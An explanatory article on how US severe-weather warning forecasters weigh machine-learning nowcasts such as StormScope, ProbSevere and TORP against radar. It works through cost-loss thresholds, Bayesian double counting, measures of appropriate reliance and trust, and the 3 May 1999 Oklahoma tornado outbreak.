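# How warning forecasters use, override and over-rely on machine-learning nowcasts

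## The warning decision and the guidance that machine learning adds

A severe weather warning is an official message that a tornado, large hail, damaging wind or a flash flood is under way or about to begin in a particular place. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues these warnings from its local forecast offices, where a warning forecaster on shift decides whether to issue, change or end each one. The forecaster usually works from a nowcast, a forecast for the next few minutes to about six hours based mainly on current observations.

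For most of the history of weather radar, people made nowcasts by watching storms on a screen and judging where they would go next, with some help from simple detection algorithms. Forecasters can now also consult nowcasts from machine-learning models trained on years of radar, satellite and lightning data. Meteorologists call any such output guidance, meaning information that forecasters consult before deciding whether to issue a warning. A more accurate model doesn't automatically lead to better warnings, because a forecaster with only a few minutes still has to decide how much to trust it. Much of what researchers know about that decision comes from testbeds, where forecasters try experimental tools on live or replayed weather without issuing real warnings.

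### From the first echo to the warning polygon

Radar supplies most of the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Weather Radar* (2026) lists 158 radars in the national network, 142 of them in the conterminous United States. Each antenna scans at a series of elevation angles. In storm modes, a full set takes roughly four to six minutes, and operators can add passes at the lowest angle to refresh it about every two minutes. The two measurements that matter most here are reflectivity (the strength of the returned signal, which rises with the size and number of raindrops or hailstones) and radial velocity (how fast the targets move toward or away from the radar). Both are base data, meaning measurements before an algorithm turns them into a detection or a probability.

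Suppose a small radar echo appears west of a town at 3:40 p.m. Fifteen minutes later, after about three full scans, its reflectivity has risen sharply several miles above the ground, a common sign of growing hail. At 4:05 the lowest scan shows strong inbound winds right next to strong outbound ones, so the storm is rotating at low levels. The forecaster compares this with the day's earlier forecasts, checks satellite images, lightning and any spotter reports, and watches the other storms in the area. Researchers call this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The forecaster then has to judge whether the storm will produce a tornado, hail at least 1 inch across or gusts of at least 50 knots (the usual American thresholds for "severe"), and if so, where and how soon.

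If the answer is yes, the forecaster draws a polygon over the area the storm should cross, often in the next half hour to an hour, sets an expiry time, picks the hazards and sends the warning. The published text is short. On the evening of 25 May, the National Weather Service (2026) issued a marine warning for waters around Devils Island in Lake Superior that gave five corner points, a storm moving at 26 knots from the west-northwest, gusts to 40 knots and large hail. It listed the source as "Radar indicated", which generally means that no one there had yet reported the hazard.

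Forecasters keep updating a warning after they issue it. In the National Weather Service's *Severe Weather Statement* (2026) of 25 June, the office in Cheyenne, Wyoming, cancelled one part of a warning 13 minutes before it would have expired, because the storms had already left that area. The storms were moving at 50 knots, which is nearly 8 km in five minutes. A full radar scan comes only about every five minutes, so the radar picture is always somewhat out of date. Faster radar reduces this delay. On 28 April 2026, according to the University of Oklahoma, forecasters in Norman used an experimental phased array radar, which steers its beam electronically, after their regular radar developed technical problems. Its data played a large part in a decision to issue a tornado warning.

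Flash floods develop differently, and the evidence can build over an hour or more. The forecaster needs to know how much rain has fallen, on what ground, and how much more is coming. *Improved MRMS weather forecasting system marks over a decade of innovation* (Price, 2025) describes two systems that forecasters rely on for this. Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor (MRMS) merges the national radars with other observations into maps of storms and rainfall. FLASH uses such rainfall estimates to predict flooding.

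A warning decision can go wrong in two ways. A miss is an event with no warning, and it leaves people without time to take shelter. A false alarm is a warning with no event, and it interrupts work and travel and may make people slower to believe the next one. Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, remark that for rare events misses are often the more costly error. That is a general assertion about rare-event prediction, and they did not measure the cost of either. The same paper sets out the standard scores, with *a* for hits, *b* for false alarms and *c* for misses:

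- probability of detection = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of events that the forecast caught;
- success ratio = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of "yes" forecasts that came true (the false alarm ratio is one minus this);
- critical success index = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), which penalizes both errors at once.

Someone who warns more readily will usually raise the first score and lower the second. Counting the errors is also harder than it looks from the formulas. In *LightningCast Ending Time*, a post from the National Severe Storms Laboratory, a testbed forecaster describes a practice severe thunderstorm warning in southern Texas that was based partly on experimental satellite guidance. No storm reports came in, but a radar-based estimate afterwards put the largest hail at about 1.13 inches, just over the threshold. Without reports, the warning counts as a false alarm, but the hail may well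 have fallen where nobody measured it.

### Models that predict radar images

One family of learned nowcasts produces pictures of future radar. A forecaster can loop them on the screen much like the real thing.

DeepMind and the UK's Met Office published DGMR, a deep generative model of rainfall, in 2021. It uses about 20 minutes of radar images to predict the images for the next 90 minutes. NowcastNet uses a sequence of radar-derived rainfall maps to forecast rainfall up to three hours ahead. One of its two neural networks learns how rain areas move, grow and weaken, and the other adds finer detail that the first can't resolve.

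StormScope is newer and uses more inputs. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Nvidia and American severe-storm laboratories trained it on eight satellite channels, satellite lightning observations and the MRMS radar mosaic. It uses the last hour of these data to predict all the same fields ten minutes later, then feeds each prediction back in to predict the next ten minutes. Because it is generative, it can produce many plausible futures from the same start. Forecasters call such a set an ensemble, and the share of members that show a strong storm in a given place serves as a probability.

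Pathak and colleagues compared StormScope with the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), which simulates storms with physical equations and supplies guidance for the next few hours. They used 929 forecasts from March to August 2025 and scored them within neighborhoods 33 km wide. For moderate to heavy rain (echoes of at least 40 dBZ, the unit of reflectivity), StormScope detected 75% of echoes at 30 minutes and 50% at two hours, against 47% and 34% for WoFS, with fewer false alarms. These gains are large, but the developers reported them about their own system. The advantage also shrinks with time, and for the most intense echoes (55 dBZ, very heavy rain or hail), both systems detected about 10% or less at two hours. StormScope had a higher critical success index than NowcastNet for the most extreme intensities over the first 100 minutes, while NowcastNet did slightly better on less intense rain.

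StormScope predicts radar images but does not output hail size or wind speed. The forecaster has to infer the hazard from the predicted image, as they would from real radar.

### Models that attach a probability to a storm

The other family produces a number instead of an image. ProbSevere, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency) developed with the University of Wisconsin–Madison, finds each storm on the radar mosaic and outlines it. NOAA (2025) describes it as a part of MRMS that combines radar, satellite and lightning data. Version 3 has four models, which give the probabilities of severe hail, severe wind, a tornado, and any of the three, according to *ProbSevere v3*, a page from CIMSS, the Wisconsin institute that helped build it. The previous version updated the tornado probability every two minutes and looked 60 minutes ahead,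 using rotation on radar, lightning, and a weather model's analysis of the surrounding atmosphere.

The Tornado Probability Algorithm, or TORP, addresses the narrower question of whether a patch of rotation has a tornado now. It uses a single radar's lowest scan (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *The Tornado Probability Algorithm*). TORP first looks for patches where the wind changes sharply from one side to the other. It then summarizes the radar values within 2.5 km of each patch's center as 62 predictors, such as the strongest rotation and the median of another measurement. These go into a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree sends the storm through a series of yes-or-no thresholds to an endpoint, then gives the fraction of training cases ending there that had a tornado. TORP displays the average of the 500 fractions.

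If a TORP probability of 50% or more counts as a "yes", the algorithm has a probability of detection of 57% and a false alarm ratio of 50%. For every 100 tornadic radar samples, it would flag 57, miss 43, and raise another 57 false alarms, for a critical success index of about 0.36. Sandmæl and colleagues found that it still performed far better than the detection algorithm it is meant to replace. Only 6.9% of the samples in their test data were tornadic, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right 93% of the time without detecting any tornadoes.

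LightningCast is slightly different because it gives a probability for any location rather than for an outlined storm. Its developers trained it to predict lightning recorded by a satellite sensor (Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2024, *NOAA's ProbSevere LightningCast*). Version 1 uses satellite images to estimate the chance of lightning within the next hour. Version 2 also uses radar reflectivity from the level of the storm where the temperature is −10°C (CIMSS, 2026, *LightningCast v1 vs v2*).

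### What is in routine use

Forecasters meet these systems at quite different stages of maturity.

| System | Time covered | Status for US warning forecasters, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DGMR | Next 90 minutes | Published research model |
| NowcastNet | Next 3 hours | Published research model |
| StormScope | Next 3 hours, with most skill in the first 2 | Experimental; in a 2026 testbed |
| ProbSevere version 3 | About the next hour | Routine since August 2025 |
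| TORP | The present | Available in real time, apparently not yet a standard radar product |
| LightningCast version 1 | Next hour | Scheduled for routine operation from 27 May 2026 |
| LightningCast version 2 | Next hour | Experimental; in a 2026 testbed |

The National Weather Service announced ProbSevere version 3 for late July 2025 in *Upgrade of Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor (MRMS) to version 12.3* (2025). It promised more reliable probabilities, better detection and fewer false alarms than version 2, but gave no figures. NOAA's *NCCF Product Upgrade 1.26-3.2* (2026), a reminder sent a week before the planned switch, gives the date for LightningCast.

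TORP's operational status is less clear. CIWRO's *AI Tools* (2025), a brochure from the Oklahoma institute that developed it, says that forecasters have received its probabilities in real time and used them in warning decisions. But NOAA's *Release Notes* (2026), updated in April, do not list it among the enhancements in the radar network's new software. StormScope is already spreading beyond its developers. Meteorological Technology International's *Colorado State University and Nvidia partner to extend severe storm prediction* reports that a university team has trained and deployed a hail version for Colorado and Wyoming. Operational meteorologists in the 2026 testbed gave StormScope's forecasts a median score of 8 out of 10, but these ratings are not evidence that it improves warnings.

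### Why the forecaster cannot see inside

Older tools are easier to check. The Tornado Detection Algorithm, which TORP's developers want to replace, flags a storm when differences in velocity between neighboring radar samples exceed set thresholds. A forecaster who doubts a detection can look at the same differences in the velocity data.

With TORP, the forecaster can hover over a storm and read many of the predictor values, with tags from "low" to "extreme". This is useful and more than many models offer, but the values don't show how 500 trees combined them into 60% rather than 30%. Other models use more inputs than TORP. One of those that Flora and colleagues built to predict severe weather two to six hours ahead has 175. They also trained a neural network for the same task. The first model's probabilities never rose above 60%, while the neural network's went up to 100%, so a forecaster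 who sees "60%" needs to know which model produced it.

Machine-learning guidance can also fail in unfamiliar ways. By contrast, when a test of the new radar software at Flagstaff, Arizona, produced rainfall estimates that were too high, NOAA's engineers could explain the error. The beam was running almost along the layer where snow melts into rain, which spoiled a correction. Anyone who knows this can guess where the error will recur. Sandmæl and colleagues can describe some of TORP's weak points in similar terms. It gives false alarms where velocity data are poor, and it does much worse in the western United States, where it had few storms to learn from. But TORP also keeps running with up to a quarter of its predictors missing, filling the gaps with average values from its training data, so it still produces a probability even though its accuracy drops.

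Image models raise a different problem, because their forecasts can look more certain than they are. Many earlier methods produced blurrier images at longer lead times, and forecasters could read the blur as a sign of uncertainty. StormScope produces sharp, realistic storms at every step. A single image for two hours ahead will show an intense core with crisp edges, even though the model rarely puts the most intense cores in the right place at that lead time. The ensemble shows the uncertainty, but forecasters have to look at more than one member to see it.

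### The basic terms, with one storm

Return to the storm west of the town. It is 4:05, and TORP shows a 60% chance of a tornado.

If the forecaster issues a tornado warning because of that number, and wouldn't have done so otherwise, this is *reliance* on the guidance. It differs from the trust in TORP that forecasters report in surveys, which may not match what they do. *Appropriate reliance* means following guidance when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. This takes some care to measure because forecasters don't yet know whether the guidance is right when they decide.

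An *override* is a forecaster's replacement of all or part of an automated proposal. The term fits best where software offers a first guess, an outline or value that the forecaster can accept, edit or delete. Forecasters work this way in probabilistic hazard information (PHI), an experimental American system for issuing moving hazard areas with probabilities. *Automated Severe Thunderstorm Guidance from the NOAA/CIMSS ProbSevere Model* (Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2018) describes forecasters in the 2016 and 2017 testbeds using ProbSevere within PHI to issue partly or fully automated alerts. If the 4:05 storm arrived as a first guess, lowering the 60% to 30% or turning the storm's track away from the town would be an override.

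*Dismissal* means ignoring or discounting guidance that would have improved the decision. For example, the forecaster remembers last week's false alarms and ignores the 60%, and a tornado touches down at 4:20. If the forecaster had instead set the number aside after checking the velocity data and finding them full of noise, and no tornado had followed, the same action would have been a sound override.

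*Automation bias* is relying on automated output instead of checking for oneself, and so repeating its errors. In a commission error, the forecaster acts on a wrong indication, for example by issuing a warning based on output from noisy velocity data that nobody checked. In an omission error, the forecaster misses a hazard because the automation did not flag it. TORP automatically scores only patches where rotation passes a set strength, and in its developers' analysis about 8% of storm samples with an ongoing tornado fell short of it. Such a storm gets no score unless someone clicks on it.

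*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If TORP is well calibrated, about 60 in 100 of the storms to which it gave 60% had a tornado. The 4:05 storm alone can't show whether TORP is well calibrated, because a storm that produces no tornado may be one of the other 40. Checking calibration takes hundreds of cases, far more than a forecaster is likely to remember from a season of shifts. StormScope's probabilities were better calibrated than those of WoFS, but both were too high.

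## When following or overriding guidance is the right choice

Even when the model's probability is well calibrated, the decision to issue a warning also depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss, and on whether the radar shows anything that the probability doesn't reflect. For a single storm, simple arithmetic can account for both. To judge a forecaster's habits, researchers need many storms and a definition of "appropriate" reliance that lets them count cases, and they don't fully agree on one.

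### How high the probability has to be

The cost-loss rule compares the expected cost of warning with the expected cost of staying silent. Suppose that every tornado warning has a cost *C*, because people stop work and take shelter whether or not a tornado comes. If a tornado comes without a warning, it causes a loss *L* that a warning would have prevented. When the probability of a tornado is *p*, the expected costs are:

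- with a warning: *C*
- without a warning: *p* × *L*

Warning is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, which is the same as saying when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

In a hypothetical case, the preventable loss is four times the cost of a warning, so *C*/*L* is 0.25, and the guidance gives a storm a 30% chance of a tornado. Without a warning, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 times the cost of warning, so the forecaster should warn. Seven in ten storms like this will produce no tornado, and the warnings for them will count as false alarms. Issuing those warnings is still the right decision, because a forecaster who warned only when a tornado was more likely than not would do worse over the long run.

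Nobody can measure *C* and *L* exactly for a real town. The costs fall on different people, and a hospital with patients to move has a different ratio from a household with a basement. If only half the people at risk could act on the warning, the preventable loss would halve and the threshold would double to 0.5. If false alarms make people slower to believe later warnings, that increases *C* and so also raises the threshold.

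The rule is useful even with rough numbers because it separates disagreements about probability from disagreements about stakes. Two forecasters can both accept the 30% and make different decisions because one thinks false alarms are more harmful. If that forecaster does not warn, an observer might wrongly conclude that they dismissed the guidance.

### How far radar evidence should move the probability

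Now suppose the forecaster finds only weak, disorganized rotation near the ground in the same storm's velocity data. That should lower the 30%, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 30% chance is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 3 to 7.

The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio. This is how often the evidence appears in storms that produce a tornado, divided by how often it appears in storms that don't. If 20% of tornadic storms and 60% of the others show rotation this weak beforehand, the ratio is 1/3. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

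3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7

Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. This is well below the 25% threshold, so the forecaster should not warn. The guidance pointed to a warning, and the forecaster was right to override it. That remains true even if a tornado then forms, which will happen in one of every eight storms like this.

This calculation assumes that the weak rotation was news to the model. Often it isn't. TORP, for example, computes its probability from the same low-level radar scan that the forecaster is looking at. If the model's 30% already reflects the weak rotation, the forecaster needs a different likelihood ratio. The relevant question is how often rotation this weak appears in tornadic and non-tornadic storms *among those that the model puts at 30%*. In that group the two kinds of storm will look much more alike, because the model has already used most of the difference to sort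 them. Perhaps 54% of the tornadic ones and 60% of the others show weak rotation, which gives a ratio of 0.9:

3/7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.39

This corresponds to a probability of about 28%, which is above the threshold, so the forecaster should warn. The right decision is now the opposite of what it was before, although the guidance and the radar display have not changed.

The forecaster who gets 12.5% in this second case is counting the weak rotation twice. Suppose the model's other inputs alone would have put the storm at about 54%, and the weak rotation lowered that to 30%. Dividing the odds by three then repeats most of that reduction. The remaining ratio is 0.9 rather than 1 because the forecaster may notice something the model's summary of the data left out, such as the shape of the rotation or how it has changed over several scans.

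Double counting can also make a forecaster too confident. Strong rotation with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a 30% probability to 56% if it were new information. If the model has already used it, the probability should stay close to 30%. Agreement between TORP and the velocity display adds little because both come from the same scan, though a forecaster may find it reassuring. A spotter's phone call about a funnel cloud deserves much more weight because it isn't among TORP's inputs.

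Noisy velocity data are a different problem, because they cast doubt on the 30% figure itself. Adjusting it makes little sense, so the forecaster has to start again from the evidence that is still reliable.

No display gives the forecaster the 0.9. Estimating it would require a large archive of storms with both the model's probabilities and the forecaster's own observations. Without one, the forecaster can at least ask whether the model had access to the evidence that now seems to contradict it. Even this can be hard to answer in the time available if the model has dozens of predictors.

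### Counting good and bad reliance

The common definition of appropriate reliance depends on whether the guidance turned out to be right, so it is awkward to apply to a single storm. In the second case above, the forecaster warns at 28%, and there is probably no tornado. By the common definition, the forecaster relied on bad guidance, although warning was the better choice given what anyone could have known.

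Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the common definition partly because it mixes up forming accurate beliefs about how likely the AI is to be correct with choosing well given those beliefs and the case at hand. They also object that it treats all mistakes alike, even though some are much worse than others. With a *C*/*L* of 0.25, failing to warn when the probability of the event is 28% loses only about 0.11 times the cost of a warning on average. Warning when the probability is 12.5% loses 0.5 times that cost, more than four times as much.

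Outcomes are still useful over many storms, provided that someone records the right things. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide alone first, then show them the AI's advice, then let them revise. This makes it possible to see whether the advice changed anything. From the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, they calculate two rates:

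- the switching rate (their "relative AI reliance"): of the cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer;
- the holding rate (their "relative self-reliance"): of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held to their own answer.

For each of 100 invented storms, the forecaster decides from radar alone whether to warn, then sees the guidance and makes a final decision. The guidance counts as advice to warn whenever its probability is above the threshold.

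| First decision and guidance | Storms | What the forecaster does | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps the decision | 60 |
| Only guidance right | 20 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
| Only forecaster right | 10 | Holds in 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the decision | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

The switching rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the holding rate is 7/10, or 70%. Together, the forecaster and the guidance were right 79 times. The forecaster alone would have been right 70 times, so the guidance helped a good deal, but the guidance alone would have been right 80 times. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the pair does better than either alone, so this pair narrowly fails their test.

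Counting all 100 storms would have given a very different impression. The guidance was right in 80 storms, and the final decision agreed with it in 72 of them, so the forecaster would appear to have followed correct guidance 90% of the time. In 60 of those storms, however, the forecaster had already reached the same decision unaided. The guidance was wrong in 20 storms and the forecaster rejected it in only 7, or 35%, but in 10 of the others the forecaster had already made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out cases where a person's initial decision matches the guidance.

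Guo and colleagues' framework can also show why the pair made fewer correct decisions than it could have. In the 30 storms where they disagreed, the forecaster followed the guidance in 15, 12 times rightly and 3 times wrongly. Perfect choices in all 30 would have raised the pair's total from 79 correct decisions to 90. Following the guidance in 15 storms, but only where it was right, would have given 85. So of the 11 avoidable errors, five come from following the guidance too rarely and six from following it in the wrong storms. Telling the forecaster how accurate the guidance has been might help with the first five, but avoiding the other six requires some way of recognizing when the guidance is likely to fail.

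There may be no reliable way to tell when the guidance is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognize, from random ones, which have no visible pattern. If all the guidance's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow it every time and get 80, since it is better than the forecaster on average. The forecaster in the example did better than the 75 or so expected from following the guidance in a random half of the disagreements, so they have some ability to tell good guidance from bad, but not enough to beat following it every time.

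These totals also count misses and false alarms equally. With a *C*/*L* of 0.25, a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, compared with the right decision in each case. If the pair had one fewer miss than the guidance and two more false alarms, its total of 79 would be worth more than the guidance's 80. Whether real forecasters' edits add value has to be measured with these costs taken into account.

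### What the rates look like in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tried their method on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's answer had a switching rate of 30% and a holding rate of 72%. A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. Their switching rate was 39%, and their holding rate of 69% was not significantly different from the first group's. But people with the AI's help were not significantly more accurate than people working alone, so neither group met the standard for appropriate reliance.

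Other kinds of explanation may raise one rate while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher switching rate than explanations that only highlighted features, but a lower holding rate than no explanation. If the study had reported only how often people switched to correct advice, the examples would have looked like a clear improvement.

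*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the overall gain doesn't show that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

How much of this applies to a warning desk is uncertain. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Twenty of them used novices, and only two involved people with experience of the subject or of AI. The studies also used different definitions of appropriate reliance, which makes their results hard to compare. Attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit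 effect in six. Warning forecasters know much more about storms than most of these participants knew about their tasks, which should help them recognize systematic errors but may also make them more reluctant to switch.

### Trust and reliance

Many studies of guidance ask users how much they trust it, but the answers can't stand in for a measure of reliance. Lee and See explain why in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust, in their account, is roughly the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. It makes reliance more likely, but workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using a tool also affect whether people rely on it.

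A forecaster who trusts ProbSevere may not use it during an outbreak, because there are twelve storms on the screen and no time to read the values. When the nearest radar fails, another forecaster may rely for half an hour on an algorithm they distrust. In a survey after the shift, the first forecaster would report more trust, although only the second had relied on the guidance.

Experiments outside meteorology find a similar gap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior. Lee and See describe an older, more surprising result, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. They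 suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research.

Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation more than its performance warrants, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Later researchers added the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice.

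Avoiding both problems takes more than the right average level of trust. Lee and See list three properties that trust should have:

- *Calibration* means that trust matches what the automation can do. (This is separate from the calibration of probabilities, although a forecaster needs to know about the second to achieve the first.)
- *Resolution* means that large differences in capability lead to large differences in trust. A forecaster who trusts every product "somewhat" has poor resolution.
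- *Specificity* means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole.

Specificity matters for learned nowcasts because their accuracy can vary with region, lead time and storm intensity. A single trust rating for TORP or StormScope can't reflect this variation, and a forecaster who trusted either one equally in all situations would follow it too often in some and too rarely in others.

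### How lay people used a reliable snow forecast

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, measured both trust and reliance in two experiments on a weather decision. The first had 208 student participants and the second had 163. The students were lay users and the forecasts looked a day ahead, so this is indirect evidence about warning forecasters.

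Each student decided 20 times whether a school should close the next day. Closing was correct if at least 6 inches of snow fell. A fictional weather service supplied a snowfall forecast, which pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. Nobody told the students how reliable the service was, but they saw the actual snowfall after each decision and could work it out. In half of the trials they also saw raw data, shown as icons for temperature, humidity and pressure and a map of the storm and wind.

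The two experiments differed only in their raw data. In the first, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. This imitated errors that arise because the atmosphere is hard to predict. In the second, the raw data matched the snow that actually fell, as if the algorithm had miscalculated, so a student who read the data correctly could have caught the errors.

Students followed the 90% reliable forecasts about 90% of the time, but in both experiments they made significantly fewer correct decisions than they would have by always following the forecasts. They followed the 70% reliable forecasts about 85% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second. Short holds that people should follow guidance about as often as it is right, and concludes that students under-used the better forecasts and relied too heavily on the worse ones.

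The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow, because overriding guidance as often as it is wrong only helps if the overrides fall on the errors. In a yes-or-no choice where both errors count equally, a person who can't tell which forecasts are wrong should follow all of them, as long as they are right more than half the time. Following every 90% reliable forecast gives 90% correct decisions, while following a random 90% of them gives (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 82%. At 70% reliability, following every forecast gives 70%, and following a random 85% of them gives 64%.

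The students were less likely to follow forecasts close to 6 inches, which is where all of the consequential errors occurred. This was reasonable, but they couldn't identify the wrong forecasts from closeness to 6 inches alone. They also overestimated the better service's error rate, putting it at 16% to 18% when it was 10%. Even if the rate had been 18%, they would have done better to follow the service every time unless they had some way to spot the errors.

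The raw data did not improve decisions in either experiment. In the first, the data made students less accurate without clearly changing how often they followed the forecast. In the second, students with raw data followed the forecast less often but were no more accurate. Some found the icons confusing, which Short acknowledges as a limitation. Still, about four in five students preferred the forecasts with raw data, and more than half in each experiment wrongly believed these forecasts were more accurate. In the second experiment, the raw data raised students' trust in the service but made them less likely to follow its forecasts, so anyone measuring only trust would have wrongly expected students to follow them more often.

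The result doesn't imply that forecasters would do better without radar, because they have years of practice in reading base data, while these students had a brief key to the icons. But it shows that access to the underlying data isn't enough if people can't use them to find the errors. Students in Short's study also saw the forecast before making any decision of their own. This leaves out the first step in Schemmer and colleagues' method, so we can't calculate how often students switched to the forecast or held to their own view.

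## How forecasters weigh guidance against radar under time pressure

Short's students received a finished forecast and then decided whether to accept it. Warning forecasters usually build up their view of a storm over several radar scans. Guidance may reach them before they have looked at the storm or when they have nearly made up their minds, and the same 40% probability can affect their judgment quite differently depending on when it arrives.

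### The steps of the decision on 3 May 1999

On 3 May 1999, 59 tornadoes struck the area served by the forecast office in Norman, Oklahoma, within ten hours. In *Warning Decision Making Process During the 3 May 1999 Tornado Outbreak*, Quoetone, Andra and Bunting reconstruct how the staff made their decisions. The paper is not an experiment, and it is partly an insider's account because Andra worked at that office. The detection algorithms of the time applied fixed rules to the radar data and did not learn from past storms.

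The forecasters began with the storm environment, which led them to expect large hail and perhaps a few tornadoes that day, mainly after dark, and they staffed the office accordingly. Interviews with experts suggest that forming such an expectation matters a great deal. *Exploring Impacts of Rapid-Scan Radar Data on NWS Warning Decisions* (Heinselman, LaDue and Lazrus, 2012) summarizes two interview studies by researchers from the firm Klein Associates. Pliske and colleagues (1997) interviewed 13 forecasters who supported the Atlanta Olympics, and Hahn and colleagues (2003) interviewed seven warning forecasters, nearly all highly experienced. Forecasters in both studies settled on a "problem of the day" and then kept watching for signs that the weather was departing from their expectations.

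Once storms form, the forecaster has to choose which to examine. Some forecasters call this routine SRAD, for "screen, rank, analyze, decide". On 3 May, up to four storms were producing tornadoes at once, and the office issued a warning product about every four minutes. The staff divided the area into sectors so no one person had to watch everything.

The forecasters then inspected the base data for each storm, relying mostly on reflectivity and on velocity with the storm's own motion subtracted, at several elevation angles. They also had to allow for areas the radar didn't cover, such as the gap directly above the antenna. Two neighboring radars were out of service that night, which made some storms harder to examine.

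Forecasters interpret these images with a conceptual model, a mental picture of how a type of storm works and what it tends to do next. For example, some rotating storms produce tornadoes in cycles, and their tops can fall and their rotation shrink just when a tornado is most likely. These signs also suggest a dying storm, and Quoetone and colleagues note that forecasters have downgraded warnings or let them expire at this point, shortly before a damaging tornado. TORP works from a single low-level scan, so its probability would likely fall as the rotation weakened. A forecaster who knew the cycle would have good reason to keep the warning going anyway.

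Experts may be better at recognizing such cases because they have seen more of them. According to a CMOS Bulletin review of *Minding the Weather*, a book on expert forecasters by Hoffman and colleagues, experts have a large mental library of past successes and failures. The review also describes forecasting as mainly visual work, which may help explain why forecasters can find a number less persuasive than an image.

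The forecasters then compared their reading of the radar with other evidence. On 3 May they used the Tornado Detection Algorithm and a similar algorithm for larger rotation as a "safety net" in case they had overlooked something. Later studies found that the tornado algorithm detected only about 5% to 17% of tornadic rotations. Spotter reports were more useful, and one person's only job was to collect and sort them.

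Missing reports can mislead too. As the most destructive tornado moved into populated areas, the staff expected many phone calls, but none came. Rather than assume the tornado had lifted, they checked the phones and found that no calls could get in or out. Forecasters need to make a similar check when an algorithm shows nothing, because the storm may be harmless or the algorithm may have missed the danger.

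Finally, the forecaster decides whether the evidence is strong enough. Quoetone and colleagues compare this to a court's standard of proof, which can range from "preponderance of the evidence" to "beyond a reasonable doubt". The standard shifts with the perceived threat, which is broadly consistent with the cost-loss rule, although the forecasters did not calculate a ratio. Gillespie, LaDue and Karstens report in *Tornado Warning Decision Making with the Probabilistic Hazard Information Tool* that even on a night with so many tornadoes, 29% of the tornado warnings were false alarms.

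Andra, Quoetone and Bunting published a fuller account of the outbreak in 2002. Heinselman and colleagues summarize it as stressing conceptual models, a focus on radar and reports from the ground, efficient use of workstations, a proactive strategy and expertise, and their list does not include detection algorithms.

The steps don't always happen in this order, and a busy forecaster may skip some of them. A National Weather Service training course warns that severe stress reduces attention and working memory, so people can't take in more information. Guidance is most valuable as a safety net in these conditions, but this is also when the forecaster is least able to check whether a threat it flags is real.

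### Different decisions from the same radar data

Forecasters can disagree about a storm even when they have the same data and no machine-learning guidance. In 2010, Heinselman and colleagues asked 12 National Weather Service forecasters, working in six pairs, to issue warnings during a replay of two storms from August 2007, one of which had produced a weak tornado that lasted about three minutes. Three pairs received a full radar scan every 4.5 minutes, and the other three received one every 43 seconds.

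All three pairs with slower scans issued tornado warnings that verified, but one warning came 4.6 minutes before the tornado and the other two gave no lead time. Of the three pairs with faster scans, two warned 18.6 and 11.5 minutes ahead, and the third missed the tornado. One of the fast-scan pairs also issued a tornado warning for the second storm, which isn't known to have produced a tornado.

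Recordings and interviews pointed to six reasons why forecasters differed: experience, conceptual models, confidence, tolerance for the risk of missing a tornado, perceived threats and trouble with the software. Forecasters with different tolerances for a miss can have different thresholds for warning even when they agree on the probability of a tornado, so better guidance wouldn't remove that source of disagreement.

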